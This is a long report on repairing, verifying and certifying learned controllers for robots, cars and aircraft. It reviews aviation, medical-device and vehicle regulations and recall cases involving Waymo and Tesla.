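CORA verified the second controller about 180 times faster than the first. A repair method that verifies the controller after every change would benefit from this speedup at every check. However, the result comes from one robot with four state variables, and Sasaki and colleagues do not report whether the second controller drives as well as the first.

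Lookup-table controllers are another option. Kresse and colleagues note that these controllers have learned policies about as good as those of ordinary networks on difficult tasks, including a simulated humanoid. The humanoid result does not include a safety proof, however. A verifier would still have to track the motion of the whole body, and an exact controller does not simplify the physics. The decision-tree policies of Cascioli and colleagues are similarly limited, since their verifier ran out of memory on every task with continuous variables.

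### Proving only part of the system

Engineers can also divide the system and give each part its own requirement. Suppose a camera network estimates the distance to an obstacle, and a small controller decides when to brake. The network must be accurate to within 2 m, and the controller must be safe for any reading with an error up to that size. At 20 m/s the car needs 40 m to stop, so the controller must be braking fully by the time its reading falls to 42 m. The proof about the controller involves only distance, speed and the reading error, however many pixels the camera has.

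This also makes repair more practical. If the car brakes late because the controller waits until the reading is 38 m, an engineer can patch the controller and repeat a small proof. If the reading was wrong by 5 m, the engineer has to repair the camera network but can keep the controller's proof.

Corsi and colleagues similarly divided their robot's software between a large model and a small, partly verified network. The weak point of such designs is the requirement that the large part must meet. Nobody can prove that a camera network is accurate to within 2 m in all weather, so engineers have to support that claim with tests, even though the safety of the whole car depends on the claim being true.

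### Faster hardware and statistical guarantees

Graphics processors (GPUs) can check many boxes at the same time. ReachECO's reachability analysis runs on a GPU, and CROWN-Reach can use one for the network while ordinary processors handle the physics. The competition does not show how much this helps, because its published server specification lists no GPU. The gain is also limited, because at 10 cells per variable, a computer 1,000 times faster can handle only three more variables in the same time.

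Faster methods can also be less accurate. Kresse and colleagues chose their coarse bounds on the car's motion partly because a GPU can compute them efficiently. They suggest developing methods that give tighter bounds and still run well on GPUs.

The number of runs needed for a statistical guarantee depends on how rare failures must be, not on the system's dimension. At 99 per cent confidence, 459 failure-free runs support a failure rate below 1 per cent, whether the system is a pendulum or a robot with a camera. Proof and sampling therefore suit different parts of a large system. Sampling can measure how often the camera network is wrong by more than 2 m, and a proof can show that the car stops whenever the error is 2 m or less.

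### Why not train a verifiable policy from the start?

Training a type of controller that is easy to verify is good advice for a small new controller, and the navigation results support it. But such a controller may still be unsafe and need repair. Kresse and colleagues trained five cruise-control policies of an easily verified type, and all five crashed. One of their docking controllers had no failures in testing but still needed changes to five cells before it passed verification.

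Those controllers learned without feedback from a verifier, so a defender of this approach could blame the training. Kresse and colleagues describe Trainify, a 2022 method that includes such feedback. It trains a controller, checks it, divides the state space more finely where needed and trains again until the controller meets its objectives. But this process is itself a form of repair, since it changes an existing policy after each failed check.

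Requirements also change after deployment. When Lv and colleagues added obstacles for machines that already had certificates, full retraining succeeded in only three of 20 cases. Starting again is least attractive for large pretrained driving models, because their skill comes from huge amounts of human driving data. Guan and Li object that most safe-training methods learn a policy from scratch and do not explain how to preserve an existing model's abilities.

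Training for verifiability is therefore better seen as preparation for repair than as a replacement for it. An engineer who expects to patch a controller several times has good reason to choose one that takes 2 seconds to check instead of 7 minutes.

### A common test for repair methods

The repair studies described so far have no common benchmark. Three use an under-powered car on a hill, but with different requirements: Zhou and colleagues limit its speed, Lu and colleagues give it a deadline, and Lv and colleagues add obstacles. Kresse and colleagues borrowed two problems from the verification competition but trained their own controllers for them. As a result, nobody can tell from the published figures which method would do best on the same faulty policy.

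The competition would be a convenient place to start. Its airplane problem and one of its double-pendulum problems already have controllers that several tools have shown to be unsafe, and the organisers publish the networks and the equations of motion. The organisers would first have to check that a safe controller exists for every starting state. They would also need a standard file format, which Sasaki and colleagues say closed-loop problems lack. The file for a repair problem would have to list the behaviour to preserve as well as the specification.

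Each entry should report the starting region certified, the previously verified regions lost, and the total time for repair and verification. It should also state any help the method received, such as the losing set or the correct action. A certified repair of the airplane controller without such help would be a clear advance on present results.

The organisers could use a line of cars to measure directly how repair methods scale. One car following another has two state variables, the gap and the closing speed, and each additional car adds two more, so seven cars have 12. If each variable is divided into 10 cells, each extra car multiplies the number of cells in the full grid by 100. If repair time also rose about a hundredfold with each car, a method that took one second for two cars would need over 300 years for seven. If the time only doubled with each car, seven would take about half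 a minute, and proof-backed repair could reach much larger systems than it does today.

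## What evidence do safety authorities accept for a learned controller?

A safety proof helps a manufacturer only if the authority that approves the machine accepts it as evidence. No authority is known to have accepted one for a repaired learned controller, although aviation authorities have accepted proofs about conventional software for years. The difference arises because authorities judge software against written requirements, and a trained network has none below the level of the whole task.

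### Requirements, code and tests

Developers of aircraft software have to connect everything the software does to a documented requirement and show by testing that it meets each one, as Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains. If the braking car ran on conventional software, the chain could look like this:

- Vehicle requirement: the car never hits a stationary obstacle.
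- Software requirement: at speed v, command full braking whenever the obstacle is closer than v²/10 + v/2 metres.
- Code: one line that calculates this distance and compares it with the sensor reading.
- Tests: at 20 m/s, the car brakes at 49 m and may coast at 51 m.

A reviewer can follow the chain in both directions. The threshold at 20 m/s is 50 m because the car needs 40 m to stop and covers 10 m before its next decision. If the code contains something that no requirement explains, the developer has to remove or justify it.

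The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) explains that designers cannot derive detailed requirements for a learned system and check them against the higher-level requirements. The trained weights take the place of those detailed requirements. Engineers can still use ordinary methods to show that the aircraft's computer runs the network correctly. But nothing in the list of weights corresponds to the 50 m threshold, so a reviewer has nothing to compare with the stopping distance.

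The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE concluded in a joint 2021 report that existing aeronautical standards are not adequate for certifying AI in safety-critical systems (reported in Warwick, *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*).

Like training, a repair adds behaviour that nobody specified. When ReachECO patched a docking controller, an engineer could trace each change to a failed proof and then to the speed limit. In that respect the patch is easier to explain than the rest of the controller. But the speed limit left several safe actions to choose from, and a solver picked the new ones partly because they were close to the old ones. Retraining is even harder to trace, because no one can say which failure a particular weight was meant to correct.

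The FAA and NASA are studying an alternative to this chain, called the Overarching Properties. A developer would have to argue that a system has three properties. Intent means the written description captures what people want from the system. Correctness means the system does what the description says, and innocuity means anything else it does causes no unacceptable harm. The FAA calls innocuity the largest challenge for AI.

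Innocuity is easier to review after a local edit than after retraining, and this advantage has little to do with proof. If a patch changes 39 cells, a reviewer can check what else each change might do, whereas retraining may have changed the action in any state.

### Which aviation documents cover reinforcement learning?

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone furthest in writing guidance. Its non-binding concept papers show applicants what evidence to prepare. The latest, EASA (2026), adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent.

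| Document | Status | Learning methods covered |
|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 2 | Published March 2024 | Machine learning, but not reinforcement learning |
| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Published 3 June 2026, comments due by 12 August | Adds reinforcement learning |
| EASA rule proposal NPA 2025-07 | Published 10 November 2025, comments closed in March 2026 | Supervised and unsupervised learning |
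| FAA roadmap | Published July 2024 | Learned systems in general, with no mention of reinforcement learning |
| SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324, Issue 1 | In draft in August 2025, publication then planned for June 2026 | Supervised learning |

The rule proposal matters more than the concept papers because it is meant to become regulatory material. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, EASA intends to extend the proposal to reinforcement learning later. In September 2026, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not yet responded to the comments and that a second proposal would apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. A European applicant with a reinforcement-learning controller therefore has draft guidance but no finished rule.

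EASA can approve a system without waiting for the rule by writing special conditions, which are requirements for a feature of one design that existing rules do not address. It has already applied its first two concept papers to projects in this way. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* mentions a system for detecting other air traffic that EASA might certify early in 2026. That would be a limited precedent for learned controllers, because the system detects traffic but does not decide where the aircraft goes.

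The joint standard ARP6983 / ED-324, from SAE International and EUROCAE, is meant to fill the gap identified in 2021. According to their slides for an FAA meeting, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue covers only models that learned from labelled examples and no longer change in service. Reinforcement learning is to follow in Issue 2. The schedule for Issue 1 was uncertain because the committee was still working through about 1,800 comments and EUROCAE has also listed a target of 31 December 2026.

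The draft also restricts machine learning to functions at design assurance levels C, D and E. Aviation engineers assign these levels according to the effect a failure could have, from A, where it could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. The draft would therefore exclude a reinforcement-learning controller whose failure could bring down an airliner, both for how it learned and for its assurance level.

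Cascioli and colleagues trained their decision trees to imitate a neural network, and Majd and colleagues began with a policy that imitated people. Both methods are supervised learning, so the draft's wording might admit such a controller even though it acts in a closed loop. But because the draft excludes controllers by training method, it would exclude even an identical controller produced by reinforcement learning.

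Approving these controllers mainly on accuracy figures could be risky. SAE International and EUROCAE equate safety in machine learning with meeting performance thresholds and accepting some error. A threshold can work for a detector if the rest of the system tolerates a known error rate. But a controller, such as the icy-road truck policy of Cascioli and colleagues, can succeed in most runs and still be unsafe, so it needs evidence about whole runs as well as single outputs.

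Aviation has a near precedent. The FAA notes that the newest standards for airborne collision-avoidance systems, ACAS X, replaced hand-designed rules with risk models developed through machine learning. The designers computed the table of advisories by dynamic programming, a method closely related to reinforcement learning, instead of writing each entry as a requirement. However, the table is fixed, everyone uses the same one, and the main version of ACAS X advises pilots and does not fly the aircraft, so it is weak evidence of how an authority would treat one company's repaired network.

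### What EASA asks applicants to show

In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) acknowledges that the conventional method of deriving detailed requirements from higher-level ones may not fully describe a learned system's behaviour. It suggests asking applicants what the system is for, what its operating limits are, and whether the validation covers normal, abnormal and extreme conditions. It says applicants should also show that the training data represent actual use and that the model works on cases not used in training.

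An auditor can inspect the images used to train a camera network. A control policy trained by reinforcement learning produces its own data by acting in a simulator, and the states it visits change as it improves, so an auditor would have to examine the simulator and the choice of starting states instead. After a repair, the policy may also visit states that were rare in its earlier training data.

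A certificate fits another part of EASA's approach rather well. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the opening chapters of Proposed Issue 03, EASA accepts that nobody can check every behaviour of a learned system. Instead, the applicant declares the conditions in which the system will work, and this declared domain partly makes up for the missing link to requirements. A certificate already states its domain exactly, as a set of starting states, a range of disturbances and a length of time.

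### Road vehicles: voluntary standards and safety cases

In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and no agency approves the control software beforehand. European authorities approve vehicle types before sale. The main technical standards on learned controllers are voluntary unless a law or a customer's contract requires them.

ISO 21448:2022 covers vehicles that are dangerous even though nothing has broken, such as the car that brakes too late. It sorts driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. In this scheme, a counterexample turns an unknown hazard into a known one, and a successful repair removes it. A repair that makes the controller unsafe in another situation adds an unknown hazard that will not appear in the list of corrected failures.

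ISO/PAS 8800:2024 is specific to AI in road vehicles and covers safety over the whole development and deployment life cycle, according to SAE International's *Verification and Validation of AI/ML-Based Systems in Ground Vehicles* (2026). The SAE document is an information report with no mandatory requirements. A companion report, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Ground Vehicles* (2026), warns that safety measures can conflict.

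UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case. This is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The standard lists the topics the argument must address but does not prescribe a technology or a number of test miles. A developer could therefore include a repair certificate today, but an independent assessor would decide whether it was persuasive, and one assessor's acceptance would not bind the next.

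### Guards as a route to approval

A manufacturer can avoid much of this difficulty by certifying a guard instead of the policy. ASTM F3269, issued in 2017 and revised in 2021, describes how to bound a complex aircraft function with a monitor and a backup, as Simplex and shielding do. Engineers assure the monitor, the switch and the backup to the level required for the hazard, and can then assure the learned policy to a lower level.

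A regulator may accept an ASTM standard for only some purposes. The FAA, for example, accepts these standards for particular rules. AVweb's *FAA Accepts Updated Part 23 Certification Standards* reports that the agency accepted a different one, F3264-25, for complying with 65 sections of its rules for small aeroplanes. Manufacturers can still propose another way to comply.

In 2024, the FAA listed run-time assurance for learned systems as a subject for research. It asked whether the monitor's model is correct, how confident anyone can be that the backup is safe, and why the backup isn't the primary system if it can guarantee safety. The usual answer to the last question is that a cautious backup performs worse than the learned controller.

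Run-time assurance does not establish that the policy performs its intended function, which FAA rules require in addition to limiting the harm from failures. If the guard sent an aircraft into a holding pattern on every flight, the aircraft might never crash but would be useless. Frequent interventions would also weaken the argument that the backup is for emergencies. A repair that made interventions rarer could help even without a certificate, because an authority could see directly that the guard now intervenes once in 1,000 flights instead of once in ten.

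### Learned pilots in the X-62A

The best-known flights by learned controllers took place outside civil certification. The X-62A is an F-16 fighter that the US Air Force modified so that experimental software can fly it. In a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, teams trained agents by reinforcement learning and began flying them in the X-62A in December 2022. In September 2023, an agent flew close-range mock combat against an F-16 with a human pilot.

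Pilots sat in the X-62A throughout and could switch the agent off, but DARPA reported that they did not need to during the dogfights. DARPA also reported more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights. That pace would be very hard to match if each version needed civil certification. The figure counts lines of code, so it does not measure how much the learned policies changed.

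These flights show that a flight-test organisation will let a learned policy control a fast aircraft if people can take over. They are weak evidence about the policies themselves. Even if none of the 21 flights had needed an intervention, the true intervention rate could be as high as 13 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. That calculation also assumes that the software stayed the same, but it changed.

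Later work has extended the experiment. The Air Force's VENOM programme converts more F-16s into test aircraft for autonomous software, again with a pilot on board, and another DARPA programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, moves on to longer-range combat with several aircraft. Neither programme gives an airline or a maker of delivery drones an approved way to certify a controller, because a military test organisation can accept risks to its own trained crew that a civil authority would not accept for passengers.

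### Proof of the product, or evidence about how it was made?

These documents reflect a disagreement over what should persuade an authority. People who want proof argue that records of a careful process provide too little information about a particular network. Kresse and colleagues trained five cruise-control policies of the same kind, and some crashed far more often than others. An auditor who read only the training records would have had little reason to prefer one to another.

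In conventional software, process evidence works partly because people can read what each stage produces. A reviewer who finds the wrong stopping distance in a requirement can have it corrected before anyone writes the code. A trained network has no readable stage between the task and the weights, so the same process evidence supports a weaker conclusion. Testing could compensate for this when failures are common, but ruling out very rare failures would take impossibly many hours.

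Those who rely on process, testing and a safety case can cite aviation's safety record, which the FAA credits to clear responsibilities, disciplined engineering, thorough testing and the management of risks in service. Most of these can reveal problems that a proof cannot. Reviewers might notice that the specification ignores the lorry behind the car, and monitoring might show that the brakes weaken after two winters. Curcio and colleagues found such a problem in a flight test, when their linear controller failed in wind that its proof had left out.

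Authorities can also use process evidence for networks of any size. They can audit how a company built a neural network with millions of weights to process camera images, whereas even the best closed-loop verifiers have difficulty with 12 state variables. If regulators accepted only proof, they would exclude most learned systems, including some that might prevent accidents.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to when the system contains a small controller. An authority would have good reason to demand a proof for a braking policy with two state variables, because a proof is feasible there and can settle a question that is hard to settle with process evidence. Nobody can supply one for the camera network. How much an authority should value the proof depends on where the remaining failures come from. Money would be better spent on proof if most dangerous failures of learned controllers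 turned out to lie within the modelled conditions, and on testing and review if most came from bad sensor readings or missing requirements.

Regulators have not yet chosen what evidence to accept for a learned controller. The FAA planned separate studies of numerical methods and black-box testing, and said that shared methods for the most critical learned systems might be possible between 2027 and 2029. A US report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), still describes uncertainty about how to confidently certify uses such as autonomous flight control.

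### Where a repair certificate would fit

In a safety case for the braking car, the certificate would support one claim among several:

| Claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| The specification includes every harm that matters | Accident records, review by experienced drivers |
| The brakes always reach at least 4 m/s² | Brake measurements, maintenance records |
| The distance reading is accurate to within 2 m | Sensor tests in many conditions |
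| Within these limits, the repaired policy never hits the obstacle | Repair certificate |
| The car's computer runs the policy that the verifier checked | Conventional software review and tests |

Such a case shows the certificate's limits. If a car crashes because its brakes slowed it at only 3 m/s², investigators can see which claim failed and who was responsible for that claim.

Aviation authorities have accepted proofs in a similar role. DO-333, a 2011 supplement to the main aviation software standard, DO-178C, lets developers replace some tests with formal proofs if the proof method never declares a false property true. Airbus had already used proofs instead of some unit tests for software on the A380. Those proofs showed that code met detailed written requirements, whereas a repair certificate shows that a policy and a model of the physics together meet a requirement on the whole machine.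 The authority would therefore have to accept the physical model as well.

It would also have to trust the verifier. Under DO-178C, a developer who relies on a software tool's output without checking it another way must qualify the tool. The rules, set out in a companion document, DO-330, are stricter for a tool that could introduce an error into the product than for one that could only miss an error. For level C software, a tool that could introduce an error must be qualified at the third of five levels, while one that could only miss an error needs the fifth, the least strict.

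If a verifier checks every repaired controller, nobody has to rely on the repair tool, even though it writes part of the controller. EASA proposes the same principle for AI-based tools, which may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their outputs. Designers could then use a solver of any complexity to pick the new actions, but they would have to show that the verifier is reliable.

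The company applying for approval would have to provide evidence that the verifier is reliable. The verifier's developer could supply test results and documents, but in aviation a tool is qualified only for its use on a particular project. Most verifiers for learned controllers come from university groups, which have little reason to maintain such documents for decades.

A small independent checker might be easier to qualify. Lv and colleagues' barrier certificates suit this approach, since a program can test the three conditions without repeating the search that found the certificate. For ReachECO, the checker could confirm that each stored region leads into the next. But if ReachECO's bounds on motion between decisions were wrong and the checker used them too, it would approve the faulty proof. Someone would have to derive the bounds independently, and the applicant would answer for the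 result, because the FAA holds companies responsible for their evidence however they produced it.

### The precedent that would settle it

A small uncrewed aircraft would be a realistic first case. The FAA suggests that level D may be enough for these aircraft, even for systems whose failure could lead to loss of control, and it encourages companies to gain experience on less critical projects. A company could train a controller by reinforcement learning, repair a fault found in testing, certify the result for a stated range of wind and payload, and ask the authority to accept the certificate in place of specified flight tests.

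The case would be informative because of the request to drop tests. If the authority welcomed the certificate but still required every test, the certificate would have saved the company no testing, and other companies would see little reason to pay for one. The authority would also have to publish its criteria, as the FAA does when it issues special conditions, and describe how the applicant qualified the verifier and justified the model. Otherwise the next applicant would have to start from the beginning.

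A refusal could be nearly as useful if the authority explained it. If the authority rejected the verifier, researchers would know to build simpler checkers. If it objected to the physical model, they would need measurements on real aircraft, and faster or more exact proofs would not help.

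## When does a repaired policy need fresh approval, and who shows that it works?

An authority approves a specific version of a controller, and a repair creates a new version. If every repair needed a new assessment, the machine would have to stand idle or run with a known fault until the assessment was done. But the machine would soon be running software the authority had never approved if the manufacturer could change the controller freely.

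Suppose a fault causes one accident every ten days across a fleet, and a review of the repair takes 90 days. Nine accidents will happen during the review. Shipping the repair at once avoids them, but the repair might introduce a new fault that causes an accident every day for a month before anybody notices. If the chance of that is 5 per cent, the expected number of accidents from shipping at once is 1.5. At 30 per cent it is nine, the same as waiting, assuming the review would have caught the new fault. How long a review should take therefore depends on how often repairs introduce new faults, and for learned controllers that rate varies widely between repair methods.

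A manufacturer can avoid part of this dilemma by restricting the machine while it develops the repair. In 2026 the robotaxi company Waymo found that its cars might slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. According to NHTSA (2026), the US road-safety regulator, Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps in all affected cars by 20 April, while it was developing a permanent remedy. Waymo also restricted freeway driving as a stopgap in the recall covered by NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). Such limits reduce the number of trips the company can offer but do not change the driving policy.

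### One patch under three sets of rules

Suppose a powered ankle has a controller built from 40,000 cells, like the controllers that ReachECO repairs, and it pushes off too hard on steep ramps. Engineers lower the torque in 40 cells and prove that the output in the other 39,960 is unchanged. A carmaker could patch a braking controller in the same way.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the ankle as a medical device. Some prosthetic parts need no clearance, but suppose this one did. The manufacturer could have included a predetermined change control plan in its original application. The FDA authorises the changes in such a plan together with the device, so the manufacturer can make them later without a new application (Ropes & Gray, 2024). The agency finalised its guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024, and the current version is *Marketing Submission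 Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes the planned changes, sets out how it will develop, validate and install them, and assesses their impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). Changes outside the plan can still require a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

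Nobody knew about the ramp fault when the manufacturer wrote the plan, so the plan would have had to describe a class of repairs instead, such as "up to 100 cells at a time, never raising the torque, each patch checked by a named verifier and tested on 50 recorded gaits". The FDA might find this too general, because it recommends that plans cover a limited number of specific changes.

Without a plan, the manufacturer must apply again if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. FDA guidance from 2017 makes an exception for software changes that only return a device to its cleared specification. The patch could qualify if the original application set a torque limit for ramps, but if the application described only a trained network and its test results, the device has no detailed specification to return to.

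Under Article 43(4) of the European Union's AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not plan in the initial conformity assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Article 43(4) also exempts changes that the provider determined in advance, but only for systems that continue to learn after sale. The patched ankle does not learn in use, so its manufacturer would have to rely on Article 3(23)'s exclusion of changes planned in the initial assessment.

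If nobody planned the patch, the answer depends on what "affects compliance" means. The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, so a patch that makes the ankle more robust affects compliance in the ordinary sense. Yet it would be odd if every improvement counted as a substantial modification. A manufacturer could argue that changing 40 cells leaves the original assessment valid. A notified body, the independent organisation that checks such products, could reply that those cells are where the device was dangerous.

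The high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. When the EU adopted the Act, the second group included medical devices that needed a notified body's assessment, but in December 2025 the European Commission proposed taking medical devices out of the Act's direct scope. Cars and aircraft are already largely outside the Act and follow their own legislation. Article 111 exempts most systems already on the market until their design changes significantly. A large repair could end that exemption, which gives manufacturers a reason to keep repairs small or delay them.

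For the car, the relevant rule is UN Regulation 156, which has been in force since January 2021 in the countries that apply it. The manufacturer needs a certified system for managing software updates. Before each update, it must assess and record whether the change affects any type-approved system. If the braking patch does, the manufacturer must go back to the approval authority, which may extend the existing approval or require a new one. If not, the manufacturer can install the patch and keep the records. The regulation covers how a company manages and installs updates, so complying with it does not show that a repair removes the fault.

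The United States does not apply Regulation 156 and instead lets carmakers certify their own vehicles. Tesla used this system to put a car without a steering wheel or pedals into commercial service in September 2026. NHTSA opened an audit of the certification's technical basis the same day (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). An American carmaker could therefore install the braking patch overnight, and the regulator would examine it afterwards or not at all.

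| Rules | When the patch needs fresh approval | Status |
|---|---|---|
| FDA | No authorised plan covers it, and it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | In use |
| EU AI Act | Nobody planned it at the initial assessment, and it affects compliance or changes the intended purpose | High-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| UN Regulation 156 | It affects a system with type approval in a way that requires an extension or new approval | In force |
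| US vehicle rules | Never in advance | In force |

None of these rules gives a lighter procedure to a manufacturer that proves a change is confined to a small region. Such a proof could still help the manufacturer argue that the change does not affect compliance, or that most of the old evidence remains valid.

### How much testing could a proof of locality save?

Suppose the old braking controller was tested in 30,000 representative runs. In 300 of them the car entered the region that the patch later changed, and all the failures occurred in those 300 runs. The patched car would behave exactly as before in the other 29,700, because it would receive the same commands throughout. The old test therefore still shows, at 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than 1 run in 10,000 both avoids the region and fails.

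The engineers need new evidence only for runs that enter the region. If they complete 300 of these runs without a failure, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 in 100 such runs fail. Since about 1 run in 100 enters the region, these failures add at most about 1 in 10,000 to the overall rate. Together, the old test and the 300 new runs support an overall failure rate below roughly 2 in 10,000. Starting again would take about 15,000 runs to support the same figure.

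Retraining loses this saving because it can change any action. The saving also depends on the new runs entering the region the way real trips do. If the engineers always start the car at the edge of the region at 10 m/s, they learn little about cars that arrive at 20 m/s.

The calculation assumes that nothing else in the car has changed. The patch must not delay other software, and whatever computes the controller's inputs must work as before. Aviation has long dealt with this kind of condition. When developers modify aircraft software, they use change impact analysis to trace which requirements, code and tests the change can affect, then repeat the affected tests. Under the DO-297 standard, authorities can also accept programs on a shared aircraft computer one at a time, provided the computer prevents each program from disturbing the memory or timing of the others. A proof of locality would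 provide a similar separation between states of one controller.

The same reasoning applies to safety cases. In 2015 Denney, Pai and Habli proposed dynamic safety cases, which engineers keep updating after approval with data from the machine in operation. After the braking patch, engineers would have to reopen the claims that the policy never hits the obstacle and that the car's computer runs the verified software. The claim about the brakes could stand, unless the patched car brakes so much more often that the pads wear faster.

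No public record shows an authority allowing tests on a learned controller to be skipped because of a proof that a repair is local. The existing precedents involve conventional software.

### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's recall over stopped school buses shows that a change to one part of a system can cause a failure in another. In many US states, drivers must stay stopped while a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Between September and November 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove on too early.

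Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars already had a feature for getting out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes classified a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and moved the car on. Proving that the new method altered only a few predictions would not have shown that the release was safe, because the danger came from how the existing feature used the changed predictions.

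| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | First known case of the fault |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to install a fix outside its normal release schedule |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the fix on all 3,067 affected vehicles |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall report |
| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo car passes a stopped school bus in Austin, Texas |
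| 9 November 2026 | NHTSA announces an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate |

The fix reached every car within 18 days of the decision, and the recall report followed 23 days later. Requiring prior approval would have delayed the fix, but it might also have led somebody to test the August release around school buses.

Violations continued after the fix, although the earliest evidence is ambiguous. In a letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), Austin's school district (Austin ISD) counted 19 violations since the start of the school year. Five came after Waymo assured the district on 5 November that software updates were in place. But the rollout was only beginning that day, so some of the cars involved may still have had the old software.

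That does not explain the later violations. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports that Waymo cars committed at least four more between the November update and late January. The district had previously counted about 1.5 a week. At that rate, there would have been about ten in the school weeks between the end of the rollout and late January. If the cars met about as many school buses as before, the update may have reduced the violations without eliminating them.

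One of these violations had a different immediate cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes the incident. On 12 January an empty Waymo car stopped correctly for a school bus in Austin. Its software then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus. To prevent the Waymo violation, the company would have had to change the remote-assistance procedure or stop the car from acting on an answer that contradicted its cameras. Changing how the software weighs blocking a bus against waiting for it would not have helped.

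In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a remedy worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that, according to NHTSA, most of the incidents occurred after November 2025. The period before the fix lasted about two months and the period after it almost a year, so the higher count does not mean the fix made matters worse. Waymo replied, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Citations are also an incomplete measure, because somebody has to witness or film a violation, and few school buses run in summer.

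To compare the periods properly, investigators need the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus. Waymo says its cars meet thousands of school buses a week. If they met 2,000 a week, it would take 15 weeks without a violation to show with 95 per cent confidence that the cars fail less than once in 10,000 encounters. Any release that changed the relevant behaviour in those weeks would restart the count.

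The public evidence does not show that the original fault was in a learned component. Waymo has published research on neural networks that predict how other road users will move, so the changed prediction method may well have been learned, but the company did not say so in the recall report. Nothing in the report suggests that reinforcement learning produced the decision to drive on. The case is evidence about how companies and regulators handle repairs to automated driving, and only indirectly about repairs to learned policies.

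### Tesla's Autopilot recall

The Tesla recall is less closely related to policy repair, but it is a more detailed example of a regulator checking a remedy. Autopilot steers and controls speed while a human driver supervises. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2 million cars because the system's controls might not prevent drivers from misusing it. During its investigation, NHTSA had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a role. In April 2024, it opened a recall query to check the remedy. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) gives the reasons.

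The remedy had five parts, including larger warnings, stricter monitoring of the driver and a one-week suspension for repeated inattention. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, lists several concerns:

- Twenty cars had crashed with the remedy already installed. Nine hit something in their path, six lost grip, and in five the driver had accidentally switched off the steering but not the speed control.
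- With the cabin camera covered, NHTSA's testers found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the remedy.
- One part, a single pull of a lever to activate Autopilot, was off by default in cars already on the road. Drivers could switch it on and off, even while driving.
- Tesla had changed the settings of another part after releasing it.
- Tesla had also released updates against skidding on wet roads and certain high-speed collisions without making them part of the recall.

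The remedy might have prevented other crashes, so the 20 crashes alone do not show that it failed. NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the remedy, which would let the agency compare crash rates. It also asked whether Tesla had predicted how many crashes the single-pull setting would prevent.

Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, told Fortune (2024) that he "struggled to believe" much analysis had gone into proving that the changes would improve safety. In NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), Tesla reported having remedied 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars, or 98.8 per cent, but a car counts as remedied once it has the software, whether or not the software makes the car safer. As far as is publicly known, NHTSA has not announced a finding on the remedy.

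Tesla and NHTSA described the defect as inadequate controls against driver misuse, not as a fault in a learned policy. Tesla uses neural networks to interpret camera images, and errors by those networks could have contributed to some of the nine collisions with objects in the car's path. The letter does not give the cause of those crashes.

### Who has to report a failure, and who can reproduce it?

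A standing order from 2021 requires companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles to NHTSA. The order worked as intended after a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. Waymo told the agency the same day and filed the required report five days later (NHTSA, 2026).

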